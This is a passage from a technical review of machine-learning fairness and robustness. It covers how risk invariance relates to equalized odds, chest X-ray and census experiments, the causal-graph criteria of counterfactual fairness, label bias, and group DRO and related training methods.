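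Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, also proved that in anti-causal tasks a counterfactually fair model, meaning one whose predictions would not change if the attribute had been different, must satisfy separation. A model can satisfy separation without being counterfactually fair, because separation compares groups while counterfactual fairness concerns each person. Makar and D'Amour prefer risk invariance partly because it doesn't require defining what it would mean for a particular patient to have been of the other sex.

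### When invariance implies equalized odds

For yes-or-no predictions scored by error rate, the implication also runs in the other direction. Let q_y be the share of people with A = 1 among those with label y. The average error on a test distribution is

Σ_y P(Y = y) · [e(y, 0) + q_y · (e(y, 1) − e(y, 0))]

The family allows q₁ and q₀ to vary separately between 0 and 1. If the average error stays the same when only q₁ changes, then e(1, 1) = e(1, 0). If it stays the same when only q₀ changes, then e(0, 1) = e(0, 0). Together these two equations are equalized odds. So as long as both labels occur, a classifier has the same error rate across the whole family exactly when it satisfies equalized odds.

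The formula also shows what happens when equalized odds holds only approximately. The difference between the highest and lowest average error over the family is

P(Y = 1) · |e(1, 1) − e(1, 0)| + P(Y = 0) · |e(0, 1) − e(0, 0)|

This is an average of the gaps for sick and healthy patients, weighted by how common each label is, so it cannot exceed the equalized-odds gap.

A model is risk-invariant if its error rate is stable, even if that rate is high. In the earlier hospital example, model A makes errors on 30% of every group, so its error rate is 30% whatever the mixture. If 30% of patients are sick, model B's error rate ranges from 5% when all the patients are men to 13% when all are women. Model A is risk-invariant, but model B is more accurate on every mixture. The agreement between robustness and fairness in this setting therefore depends on defining robustness as invariance.

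The converse fails for scores judged by logistic loss, the usual loss in training, which is −log r for a sick patient with score r. Risk invariance then requires only that sick women and sick men have the same average loss, which is possible even when their scores are very different. Suppose every sick woman gets a score of 0.6, while half the sick men get 0.9 and the other half 0.4. The average loss is the same for both sexes because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the model classifies all the sick women as sick and only half the sick men. A risk-invariant score can therefore violate separation badly, and Makar and D'Amour's result guarantees separation only for the best risk-invariant score.

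### Fairness as stability of prediction rates

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, reach a similar equivalence without a causal graph. They study how often a model makes positive predictions as the make-up of the population changes. Among people with label y, let π be the share who belong to group 1. If the model gives positive predictions to a share p₀ of those in group 0 and p₁ of those in group 1, the overall rate for that label is

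p₀ + π · (p₁ − p₀)

This is linear in π, with slope equal to the fairness gap for that label. The rate is constant for both labels exactly when the model satisfies equalized odds, and the largest possible change in the rate equals the gap. For yes-or-no predictions, this matches the result for error rates. Taturyan and colleagues state it for each label separately, so errors on sick patients cannot offset errors on healthy ones.

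They treat demographic parity in the same way but with a different change in the population. Each group's share of the population varies, while everything within the groups, including their base rates, stays the same. In their example, a model gives positive predictions to 80% of one group and 40% of the other. As the population shifts entirely from the first group to the second, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40%, and this drop of 40 points is the demographic-parity gap. Demographic parity therefore guarantees a kind of robustness. A lender that satisfies it will approve the same share of applicants in any neighbourhood, provided each group looks the same everywhere, but its decisions may be more accurate in some neighbourhoods than in others.

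Taturyan and colleagues also developed a training method that limits the gap and keeps the rate of positive predictions close to a chosen target. They trained income classifiers on census data from California and applied them to 11 other states, where 68% to 95% of residents were white. At the same fairness setting, their method kept the rate closest to the target in all 11. The rate still varied somewhat between states, which is unsurprising, since states differ in more than racial composition.

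### What the guarantees assume

Makar and D'Amour assume that the label causes the features and that the label and attribute do not cause each other. Age violates the second assumption for the many diseases that become more common as people get older. The proof that separation implies invariance would still hold, but the family of distributions would include hospitals where the old are healthier than the young. A model that ignored age would then lose accuracy everywhere to protect against populations that hardly exist.

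They also assume that the signs of the label can be separated from the effects of the attribute. This is plausible for pneumonia, which looks much the same in women and men, but not for heart conditions on an electrocardiogram, which look so different in children and adults that a model needs the patient's age to read the trace. Without this assumption, separation still implies invariance, but f* is no longer the best risk-invariant model. Veitch and colleagues proved that a counterfactually invariant model can then be worse than necessary, because it must ignore some information that is useful everywhere. Their example is a model that predicts star ratings from film reviews and should not depend on genre. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other kinds, his name helps predict the rating only in combination with the genre.

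Learning f* also requires training data with every combination of label and attribute that the model will be used on. If the data contained no healthy women, a model could not learn what healthy women's X-rays look like, and the rule that all women are sick would fit the data. In theory, a few examples of each combination are enough, but training becomes unreliable when a combination has very few.

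Finally, the X-rays within each label-by-attribute group must look the same in training and in use. A new scanner that produced blurrier images of larger patients could change the error rates of women and men by different amounts. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, study this kind of shift, in which the size of each group is fixed but the features within it change. A model that satisfies equalized odds on the original data may not satisfy it after such a shift, so they calculate the worst gap that could arise from shifts up to a given size. They also repeatedly drew 1,000 people from standard datasets, retrained the model each time, and found that the measured gaps varied widely between draws even though the population had not changed.

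### Four training methods on chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour tested their results on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They kept the 21,232 studies in which the patient either definitely had pneumonia or had no abnormal finding, and held out 30% of them for testing. They then removed many healthy women from the training data, so that 30% of the remaining patients had pneumonia, 90% of the sick were women and 90% of the healthy were men. Because they created the correlation between sex and pneumonia by sampling, they knew it was not causal.

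They trained the same standard image-recognition network in four ways. Three of the methods penalize differences between the network's representations of women and men, which are the internal values it computes from an image before making a prediction. The penalty is based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only if two sets of representations have the same distribution.

| Training method | Whose representations the penalty makes alike for women and men | Reliance on sex after training |
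|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No penalty | Strongest |
| Demographic-parity penalty | All patients | In the opposite direction |
| Equalized-odds penalty | Sick patients, and separately healthy patients | Weaker, but still present |
| Robustness penalty | All patients, after weighting the data to make sex and pneumonia independent | Weakest |

The equalized-odds penalty is the most direct way to enforce separation. If the representations of women and men have the same distribution within each label, the predictions must satisfy equalized odds, as *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) confirms with a short proof. The robustness penalty comes from Makar, Packer and colleagues and targets f*. It gives each patient the weight

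u(y, a) = P(Y = y) · P(A = a) / P(Y = y, A = a)

In the skewed data the weight is 6.6 for sick men, 3.4 for healthy women, 0.73 for healthy men and 0.38 for sick women. Makar and colleagues showed that weighting alone would be enough with unlimited data, but with limited data the results vary because they depend heavily on a few examples with large weights. The penalty reduces that variation, but without the weights it would bias the model.

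Makar and D'Amour measured AUROC on six test distributions, in which the share of women among the sick, and of men among the healthy, was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95%. Ordinary training did best at 90%, the share in the training data, and got worse quickly as the link between sex and illness weakened and then reversed. On the training distribution, the robustness penalty did worse than both ordinary training and the equalized-odds penalty, but it did better than both on the distributions least like the training data.

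Robustness was measured as the difference between the highest and lowest logistic loss across the six distributions, with a smaller difference meaning a more robust model. More robust models also had smaller equalized-odds gaps, measured as differences in average score between women and men with the same diagnosis. The robustness penalty did better than the equalized-odds penalty on both measures. Demographic parity did not follow this pattern, since the demographic-parity penalty produced a smaller demographic-parity gap than the robustness penalty but a less robust model.

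The six distributions are a good test for the shortcut but would miss some violations of equalized odds, because the shares of women among sick and healthy patients always change together, in opposite directions. Suppose a model's error rate was 14 points higher for sick women than for sick men, and 6 points higher for healthy women than for healthy men. If 30% of patients were sick, these differences would cancel (0.3 × 14 = 0.7 × 6), and the overall error rate would be the same on all six distributions. A model that uses female sex as a sign of pneumonia makes fewer errors on sick women and more on healthy women, so the two effects add up and the overall error rate changes across the distributions.

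### Why the direct fairness penalty did worse

Surprisingly, a penalty designed for robustness achieved better equalized odds than one designed for equalized odds. Makar and D'Amour attribute this to the small batches on which networks train. Each batch had 64 X-rays, and the equalized-odds penalty has to split them by diagnosis before comparing women with men. Because the data is skewed, an average batch contains about 17 sick women and 2 sick men, and about one random batch in seven has no sick men. An estimate of the difference between sick women and sick men from so few images is mostly noise. The robustness penalty instead compares all the women in the batch, about 22, with all the men, about 42.

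The discrepancies they measured support this explanation. The discrepancy on the training data reliably predicted the discrepancy on the test data with the robustness penalty, but much less reliably with the equalized-odds penalty. The shortage of sick men still affects the robustness penalty, because the two in an average batch, at a weight of 6.6 each, account for about 30% of the men's total weight. Makar and D'Amour accept that very uneven base rates could make the weighted penalty unstable too, and do not claim that it is always better. They suggest checking whether the equalized-odds discrepancy is much larger on validation data than on training data, and switching to the robustness penalty if it is.

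The demographic-parity penalty failed for a different reason. A model that relied only on signs of pneumonia would give women much higher scores on average, because 79% of the women in the training data were sick and only 5% of the men. To bring the averages together, the network has to give a woman a lower score than a man with the same signs, so it still uses sex, but in the opposite direction. With base rates this far apart, exact demographic parity also caps worst-group accuracy on the training distribution at about 57%.

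Veitch and colleagues saw a similar effect in text. They trained a language model to predict from an Amazon review whether the product was tagged as clothing, on data where the tag was correlated with how positive the review was. This task is anti-causal, because the kind of product influences what the reviewer writes. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews, which should not affect the prediction. A demographic-parity penalty made the model more sensitive to these swaps than it was without a penalty, and an equalized-odds penalty made it less sensitive.

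Veitch and colleagues also measured worst-group accuracy on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Negation words such as "not" are a shortcut because they are much more common in contradictions. The equalized-odds penalty raised worst-group accuracy considerably and lowered average accuracy only slightly, while the demographic-parity penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When they made the equalized-odds penalty too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair of sentences, and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

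## When the causal structure is different, or the label itself is biased

In the chest X-ray task, robustness and equalized odds coincide because pneumonia causes the signs in the image and the recorded diagnosis is correct. Many tasks don't meet both conditions. A borrower's income affects whether they repay a loan, not the reverse, so a model that ignores the protected attribute may satisfy some criterion other than equalized odds. Arrest records are a poor guide to who has committed crimes, so a model that identifies those people perfectly may look both fragile and unfair when tested against those records.

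### Different causal graphs call for different criteria

Write X(a) for the features a person would have had if their attribute had been a and everything else had been left alone. Veitch and colleagues call a model f counterfactually invariant if

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′

When A is a protected attribute, this invariance is counterfactual fairness. No dataset contains the same person with different values of A, so the invariance cannot be observed directly. But an invariant model can use only X⊥, the part of the features that A does not influence, and the causal graph implies how X⊥ must be related to A in ordinary data.

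In an anti-causal task, X⊥ and the attribute are related only through the label, so an invariant model satisfies equalized odds. In a causal task the features come first. Veitch and colleagues' example is predicting from the text of a product review whether readers will vote it helpful, where the model should not depend on whether the review is positive or negative. Books may get more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers may be readier to vote a review helpful. The type of product, U, is then a confounder, a common cause of the label and the attribute:

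X⊥ → Y ← U → A

Here X⊥ is independent of the attribute in the data as a whole, so an invariant model satisfies demographic parity. It generally violates equalized odds. Suppose half the positive reviews and half the negative ones are detailed, and readers vote them helpful at these rates:

| | Detailed reviews | Brief reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 50% |
| Negative | 50% | 10% |

A model that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review does so for 50% of positive and negative reviews alike. But it correctly labels 64% of the helpful positive reviews and 83% of the helpful negative ones, an equalized-odds gap of 19 points. The only ways to close the gap are to use sentiment or to stop distinguishing detailed reviews from brief ones. An equalized-odds penalty would therefore either undo the model's invariance to sentiment or discard useful information.

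Imposing demographic parity on an anti-causal task is the opposite mistake. The chest X-ray penalty did this and made the network rely on sex in reverse. When Veitch and colleagues tested both kinds of task on Amazon reviews, the penalty that matched the causal graph produced the more robust models in each.

A causal task does not always call for demographic parity. An invariant model again satisfies equalized odds if the label and the attribute are correlated only because both affect which examples enter the dataset, and if X⊥ contains everything in the features that is relevant to the label once the attribute is known. Veitch and colleagues call such a correlation purely spurious.

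The robustness guarantee is also weaker in confounded causal tasks. Veitch and colleagues proved that the invariant model that is best on the training data remains the best invariant model when the confounding changes, but they had to assume that the effects of X⊥ and the confounder on the label add up. This assumption would fail if detail mattered only to book buyers. The relation between text and votes would then change with the share of books, and data from one mixture would not be enough to learn how to predict in another.

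### Three ways that data collection can create the correlation

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) identifies which group fairness criterion is equivalent to counterfactual fairness when the bias comes from how the data was collected. The result assumes that the correlation is purely spurious and that no causal effects cancel exactly.

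The first case is measurement error. A tool predicts whether defendants will commit another crime, but it learns from reported and prosecuted crimes. Race affects whether a crime is recorded, such as through biased policing, but not whether a person commits it. The part of the features that race does not influence is then independent of race, and counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity.

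The second is selection on the label. A model detects a disease from laboratory tests, and both sick people and richer people are more likely to be tested. Suppose 20% of the rich and 20% of the poor are sick. All the rich get tested, but only the sick and a quarter of the healthy among the poor do. Among those tested, 20% of the rich and 50% of the poor are therefore sick. Sick people's results look the same whatever their income, and so do healthy people's, so a model that uses only the results satisfies equalized odds. It violates demographic parity because it diagnoses a larger share of the poor.

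The third is selection on the predictors. A bank has records only for people who chose to borrow from it, and that choice depended on their finances and their protected group. Suppose 90% of high earners and 60% of low earners repay, whatever their group. Half the bank's customers from group 1 are high earners, compared with 80% from group 2, because low earners in group 2 tend to borrow elsewhere. A score based on income alone means the same probability of repayment in both groups, which is the form of calibration that Anthis and Veitch use. But if the bank lends only to high earners, it approves 60% of the people in group 1 who would repay and 86% of those in group 2. True-positive rates differ by 26 points and false-positive rates by 30, even though the bank ignored group membership.

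Anthis and Veitch also found that with selection on the predictors, the most accurate counterfactually fair model on the biased data is always the most accurate model of any kind in a population without the selection. With selection on the label, this holds if the overall share of positive labels is the same in both populations. The disease example fails this condition because 29% of the people tested are sick, compared with 20% of the population, so the model's risk estimates would be too high for the population until corrected. There is no comparable guarantee for measurement error, because the model has learned from labels that are partly wrong.

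They tested this on Adult, a standard set of American census records used to predict high incomes. They gave half the people an artificial protected attribute and recoded the race of 80% of those people as "Other", so that race was correlated with the attribute. They then introduced each kind of bias and trained three models on the biased data. One used the attribute, one left it out, and the fair one averaged two predictions for each person, one made as if they had the attribute and one as if they didn't. The table gives each model's accuracy on the unbiased data, with a model trained on that data for comparison.

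| Source of bias | Attribute used | Attribute left out | Counterfactually fair | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 80.3% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the label | 85.7% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on the predictors | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

The fair model had almost no gap on the matching criterion, and sizeable gaps on the other two:

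| Source of bias | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.05 points | 9.1 points | 81.6 points |
| Selection on the label | 13.2 points | 0.2 points | 22.3 points |
| Selection on the predictors | 14.3 points | 7.9 points | 0.4 points |

Under measurement error, the fair model was 77.0% accurate on the biased labels, compared with 82.8% for the model that used the attribute. A developer with only those labels would have concluded that fairness reduced accuracy by nearly 6 points, when it actually raised accuracy by almost 2. Because Anthis and Veitch built the biases to fit their assumptions, the experiment confirms the theory but gives little evidence of how often real datasets meet those assumptions.

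### When half of one group's positives go unrecorded

Suppose a disease affects 40 out of every 100 people in each of two groups. Doctors record every case in group 1 but only half the cases in group 2. For every 100 people in group 2, the records therefore list 20 as sick and 80 as healthy, but 20 of those 80 actually have the disease.

A model that is always right flags 40 people in group 2. Of these, 20 are among the 80 people recorded as healthy, so the model's measured false-positive rate is 25%. The table compares this model with one that reproduces the records exactly.

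| | Always right | Reproduces the records |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy on recorded labels | 75% | 100% |
| Worst-group accuracy on true labels | 100% | 50% |
| Equalized-odds gap on recorded labels | 25 points | 0 points |
| Equalized-odds gap on true labels | 0 points | 50 points |
| Demographic-parity gap | 0 points | 20 points |

On recorded labels, worst-group accuracy (the robustness metric) and equalized odds (the fairness metric) both favour the worse model, which misses half the sick people in group 2. Demographic parity favours the better model because it doesn't use the labels, which is consistent with Anthis and Veitch's result for measurement error.

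But demographic parity is a good guide here only because the true rates are equal. The records would look the same if group 2 really were healthier, and then the model that reproduces them would be the right one. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call this the "no fair lunch" problem, meaning that every method for measuring or reducing bias depends on causal assumptions that the dataset cannot confirm. In one of their examples, a language model extracted the labels for a set of scans from radiology reports and was less accurate for reports in some languages, a problem no one would suspect without knowing how the labels were made.

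A real model cannot know which cases the doctors missed, but it can learn that cases in group 2 are recorded less often. Jones and Glocker write its prediction as an average over groups:

P(Y = y | X = x) = Σ_a P(Y = y | X = x, A = a) · P(A = a | X = x)

The last factor is how confidently the model can tell a person's group from the image. Suppose a patient's scan implies an 80% chance of disease. If doctors miss half the cases in group 2 at random, the chance that such a patient is recorded as having the disease is 80% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. A model that recognizes the group will give those two scores, and with a cut-off of 50% it will miss the patient in group 2. If the groups are equally large and the model can't tell them apart, it will give both patients 60% and diagnose both.

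Jones and Glocker tested this on eleven combinations of medical image dataset and attribute. They relabelled a random 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative, trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on the original labels. A classifier's AUROC for identifying the group ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where it was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy the easier it was to identify, and the other group was mostly unaffected. So the biased labels reduced accuracy largely because the models used the group as a shortcut, which is a reason to remove the shortcut even when test data with the same bias shows no benefit.

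Adding more data from the affected group may not help. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies (2025)* found that even fairly weak label bias can make it better for a disadvantaged group to be left out of the training data altogether. Without label bias, having few examples from that group had no clear effect on fairness.

### Features that predict the record but not the truth

Label bias also affects which other features a model should use. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer crimes, since fewer crimes lead to the same number of arrests there. They are therefore less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will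 use the neighbourhood to raise their risk score when it should lower the score.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that dropping a feature reduces the squared error on the true label if, given the other features, its correlations with the recorded label and the true label have opposite signs. The proof assumes that the prediction is linear in that feature. In their simplified model of policing, they varied the neighbourhood's effect on behaviour and set the other parameters to 0.4. When that effect is zero, neighbourhood has a covariance, given past arrests, of +0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future behaviour. The covariance with future behaviour becomes positive once the effect exceeds about 0.09, so the case for dropping neighbourhood depends on an effect that cannot be determined from arrest data.

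The true label is sometimes available. American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for extra care, and many of these scores predict future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tend to incur lower costs than equally sick white patients because they have less access to care. Using a synthetic copy of one system's records, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 features, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. To measure need, they counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and also selected more Black patients. Removing the features improved both accuracy and fairness when the models were judged on need, although the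 extra features would normally have helped if they were judged on costs.

### When the attribute carries real information

In other cases the labels are correct and the attribute helps predict them. *Designing Equitable Algorithms (2023)* discusses diabetes screening with a cut-off of 1.5% risk. A model that ignores race estimates one hypothetical patient's risk at 1.9% and recommends screening, although only 1.3% of such patients have diabetes. These systematic errors lead to unnecessary screening for some white patients and missed screening for some patients from other groups who would have benefited. Including race avoids them and improves calibration by group, but it violates counterfactual fairness. The average benefit may be modest. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening (2023)* estimates it at about $1.50 per person if a screening costs $100.

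Jones and Glocker proved that removing information about an attribute cannot improve predictions when the test data has the same distribution as the training data. The proof assumes unlimited data and an ideally trained model. Such a model uses the attribute's traces in an image only if they help to predict the label, so removing them either discards information that would be just as useful on the test data or changes nothing. The result explains why benchmarks that test on data like the training data rarely find any benefit from removing this information, and it implies that a benefit can appear only in a different population or on better labels.

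A disease can also look different in different groups. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks (2024)* gives the example of a group whose members are diagnosed later, so the same condition looks more severe on their X-rays. A model that used only the signs of disease would detect a larger share of the cases in that group and violate equalized odds. If late diagnosis results from poor access to care, developers may want to correct for the difference. If the difference is biological, *No Fair Lunch (2023)* considers ordinary training appropriate and suggests that models should sometimes be encouraged to use the attribute.

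*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences (2022)* makes a broader case against causal fairness criteria. It proves that, for a large class of preferences, there is almost always an unconstrained policy that everyone affected would prefer to a policy constrained by these criteria. In college admissions, anyone who valued both academic preparation and diversity would prefer the unconstrained policy. One prominent criterion would require admitting every applicant with the same probability. Anthis and Veitch's result is compatible with this, because they measure accuracy in an unbiased population where the attribute has no further bearing on the label. In practice, the disagreement is about which population a decision should serve, and whether the attribute would still be linked to the label there.

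### Whether counterfactuals about race make sense

Counterfactual fairness depends on what a person would have been like if they had been of another race. Anthis and Veitch accept that this can be ambiguous. They imagine Bob, a Black defendant rated high-risk. A white Bob might have been born to white parents, or the change might go further back. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in a mostly white one. Each version of Bob has different features, so a model could treat the real Bob fairly compared with one version and unfairly compared with another.

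In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that it is a mistake to try to isolate the effect of race. Doing so requires comparing two people who are identical in every other way, which reduces race to a sign such as skin colour. On the constructivist view, which she says most academics and judges accept, practices such as slavery, colonization and segregation produced racial categories. Race then shapes how others interpret a person's other characteristics, so changing race while holding those characteristics fixed does not isolate its effect. She concludes that identifying discrimination requires a moral theory as well as an account of what racial categories are.

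Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the objection to causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, which means that one causal link could in principle change while the others stayed intact. A textbook case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap vanished within departments, because more women applied to the competitive ones. The usual graph treats sex as a cause of the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social status, so it cannot also be an effect of sex. In their comparison, if every Catholic began attending Saturday services at a temple instead of Sunday Mass, a modular graph would imply that being Catholic still meant the same thing and had all its other effects.

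If they are right, there may be no principled way to separate the features of a person that race or sex influences from those it does not, and counterfactual invariance depends on that separation.

*Counterfactual Fairness (2017)*, which introduced the criterion, replies that claims of unfairness themselves rely on plausible causal chains from race to outcomes, even if nobody could manipulate race in practice. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations (2024)* calls the objection a "zombie" and argues that the lack of a single intervention controlling every aspect of race does not rule out some aspect being a cause. This is a fair reply to a claim about manipulation, but Kohler-Hausmann's objection is about what race is, and she grants that the practical difficulties have workarounds.

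Another reply, proposed by Greiner and Rubin in 2011, is to study the decision-maker's perception of race, which is easier to change than race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in causal inference and note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with discrimination, which could decide court cases. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that if earlier discrimination left an applicant with fewer qualifications, the employer's perception cannot explain why the applicant has fewer.

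Weinberger's own proposal starts from an experiment in which researchers sent employers similar résumés under stereotypically Black or white names and found that the name affected the number of callbacks. The experiment changed only a signal of race, not anyone's race, and the result was informative because employers take names as evidence of race. He argues that such tests are compatible with constructivism, since a social construct need not be reducible to its signs. His analysis covers discrimination by people or institutions that detect someone's race, and he accepts that causal models of race are less useful in some other contexts.

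Changing the names or pronouns in a text before giving it to a model is a test of the same kind. It is well defined, but it doesn't change features such as a person's address or employment history. Equalized odds and demographic parity can be measured without counterfactuals, but choosing between them on causal grounds requires a graph in which race is a variable. Some links in that graph are easier to defend than others. In Anthis and Veitch's example of reoffending, the link from race to whether police record a crime can be understood as officers responding to the people they see. The objection is much stronger for the link from race to past convictions, which includes the effects of where people lived, which schools they attended and how earlier officers treated them.

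## Training for the worst group and its effect on fairness gaps

Group DRO requires neither counterfactuals nor a causal graph, only a group label for every training example. It looks for the model with the smallest worst-group loss:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters and L_g(θ) is its average loss on group g. This objective does not include the difference between protected groups, so any effect on a fairness gap is a by-product.

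### How the algorithm shifts weight between groups

The worst group can change from one training step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight q_g, with all weights adding up to 1, and repeat four operations:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example and multiply the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where η is a step size that the developer chooses.
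3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the example, in a step proportional to the group's new weight.

In the CelebA hair task, suppose η is 0.5 and all four weights start at 0.25. The first draw is a blond man, and the model gives his true label a probability of only 13.5%, a loss of 2. His group's weight is multiplied by e^1, or 2.72. The second draw is a dark-haired man, and the model gives his true label a probability of 90%, a loss of 0.1. His group's weight is multiplied by only e^0.05, or 1.05.

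| Group | Starting weight | After the blond man | After the dark-haired man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.173 |
| Men, not blond | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.182 |
| Women, blond | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.173 |
| Men, blond | 0.250 | 0.475 | 0.471 |

In the parameter step, the blond man's example has a weight of 0.475 and the dark-haired man's has 0.182, so the blond man's counts 2.6 times as much. Changes to the weights accumulate, so if the weights start equal, each stays proportional to e raised to η times the sum of all losses drawn from that group so far. A group with persistently high losses therefore comes to dominate training until its loss falls. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings.

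### Why large networks need strong regularization

Group DRO doesn't help a network that fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst. It needs regularization, meaning anything that keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds on CelebA: penalizing large parameters at 1,000 times the usual strength, and stopping training after a single pass through the data.

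| Regularization | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Single pass | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularization alone increased errors on the worst group. A network that can't fit every training example will make some errors, and ordinary training concentrates them in the rare group, where they add least to the average loss. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly across groups.

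Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tunable constant. In CelebA, the added term is about seven times as large for the 1,387 blond men as for the 71,629 non-blond women. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. If C is too large, the small groups do better at the expense of the large ones.

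In a comparison with more extensive tuning, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 47.8% with ordinary training and 88.9% with group DRO. By the bound derived earlier, the equalized-odds gap could be at most 52.2 points with ordinary training and 11.1 points with group DRO.

### Methods that need fewer group labels

Labelling every training example with its group is expensive. For toxic comments, annotators would have to record every identity that each comment mentions. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids labelling the training set by briefly training a first model in the ordinary way, then training a second model on data that repeats the examples the first misclassified. A model that relies on a shortcut makes most of its mistakes where the shortcut fails, so the repeated examples should come mainly from minority groups. Over four image and text tasks, worst-group accuracy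 was on average 16.2 points higher than with ordinary training, which closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Average accuracy was 4.2 points lower. The method still needs group labels on a small validation set, to decide how long to train the first model and how often to repeat its mistakes. It also depends on which examples the first model misclassifies. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) repeated examples of the rarer label until both labels were equally common. On CelebA and on toxic comments, worst-group accuracy then fell sharply over a long training run, probably because the network memorized the few minority examples it kept seeing. They conclude that the assumptions behind Just Train Twice may hold only when the labels are balanced in a suitable way.

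Another approach is to train a model normally and then refit only its last layer, which combines the features into a prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ordinary training often learns the right features but gives the shortcut too much weight in that layer. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. They fit the new layer by logistic regression on a small set of held-out data with equal numbers from each group. This takes minutes, and it matched or outperformed the best existing methods on standard benchmarks. However, it cannot recover features lost before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack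 and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that important features are sometimes lost this way, and obtained higher worst-group accuracy by fitting the new classifier to features from all layers.

### Comparisons on tabular data

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared fairness methods and robustness methods on the same tasks. They trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets, including census records, COMPAS and German credit data. Three of the 17 were fairness methods and seven were robustness methods, including group DRO. Four were tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, with no fairness or robustness component added. The rest were standard baselines such as logistic regression. In each dataset, two attributes such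 as race and sex defined four groups. The groups did not depend on the label, so worst-group accuracy here means the lowest accuracy among groups such as white women.

The tree ensembles matched or beat the specialized methods on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap between groups. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, was significantly better than the robustness methods on both overall and worst-group accuracy. Another method had higher worst-group accuracy on only two datasets, and neither difference was statistically significant. The trees also needed much less computation. Testing 12,000 XGBoost configurations on the largest dataset took one day on a single ordinary processor, while 3,250 runs of one robustness method took 58 days of graphics-processor time.

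Gardner and colleagues also found that overall and worst-group accuracy were strongly correlated across configurations (a median of 0.87), as were demographic-parity and equalized-odds gaps (0.79). Measures of different kinds mostly did not correlate. Choosing a model by a robustness measure could even lower worst-group accuracy, as it did for group DRO when they selected the configuration with the lowest average loss on the hardest examples instead of the one with the highest accuracy.

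The robustness methods adjust parameters in small continuous steps, which standard tree ensembles do not allow, so Gardner and colleagues ran them all on neural networks. Neural networks tend to do worse than trees on tabular data, so the advantage of trees may come from the type of model. Gardner and colleagues think the likely reason is the trees' high overall accuracy. These results therefore do not show that training for the worst group is useless on tabular data.

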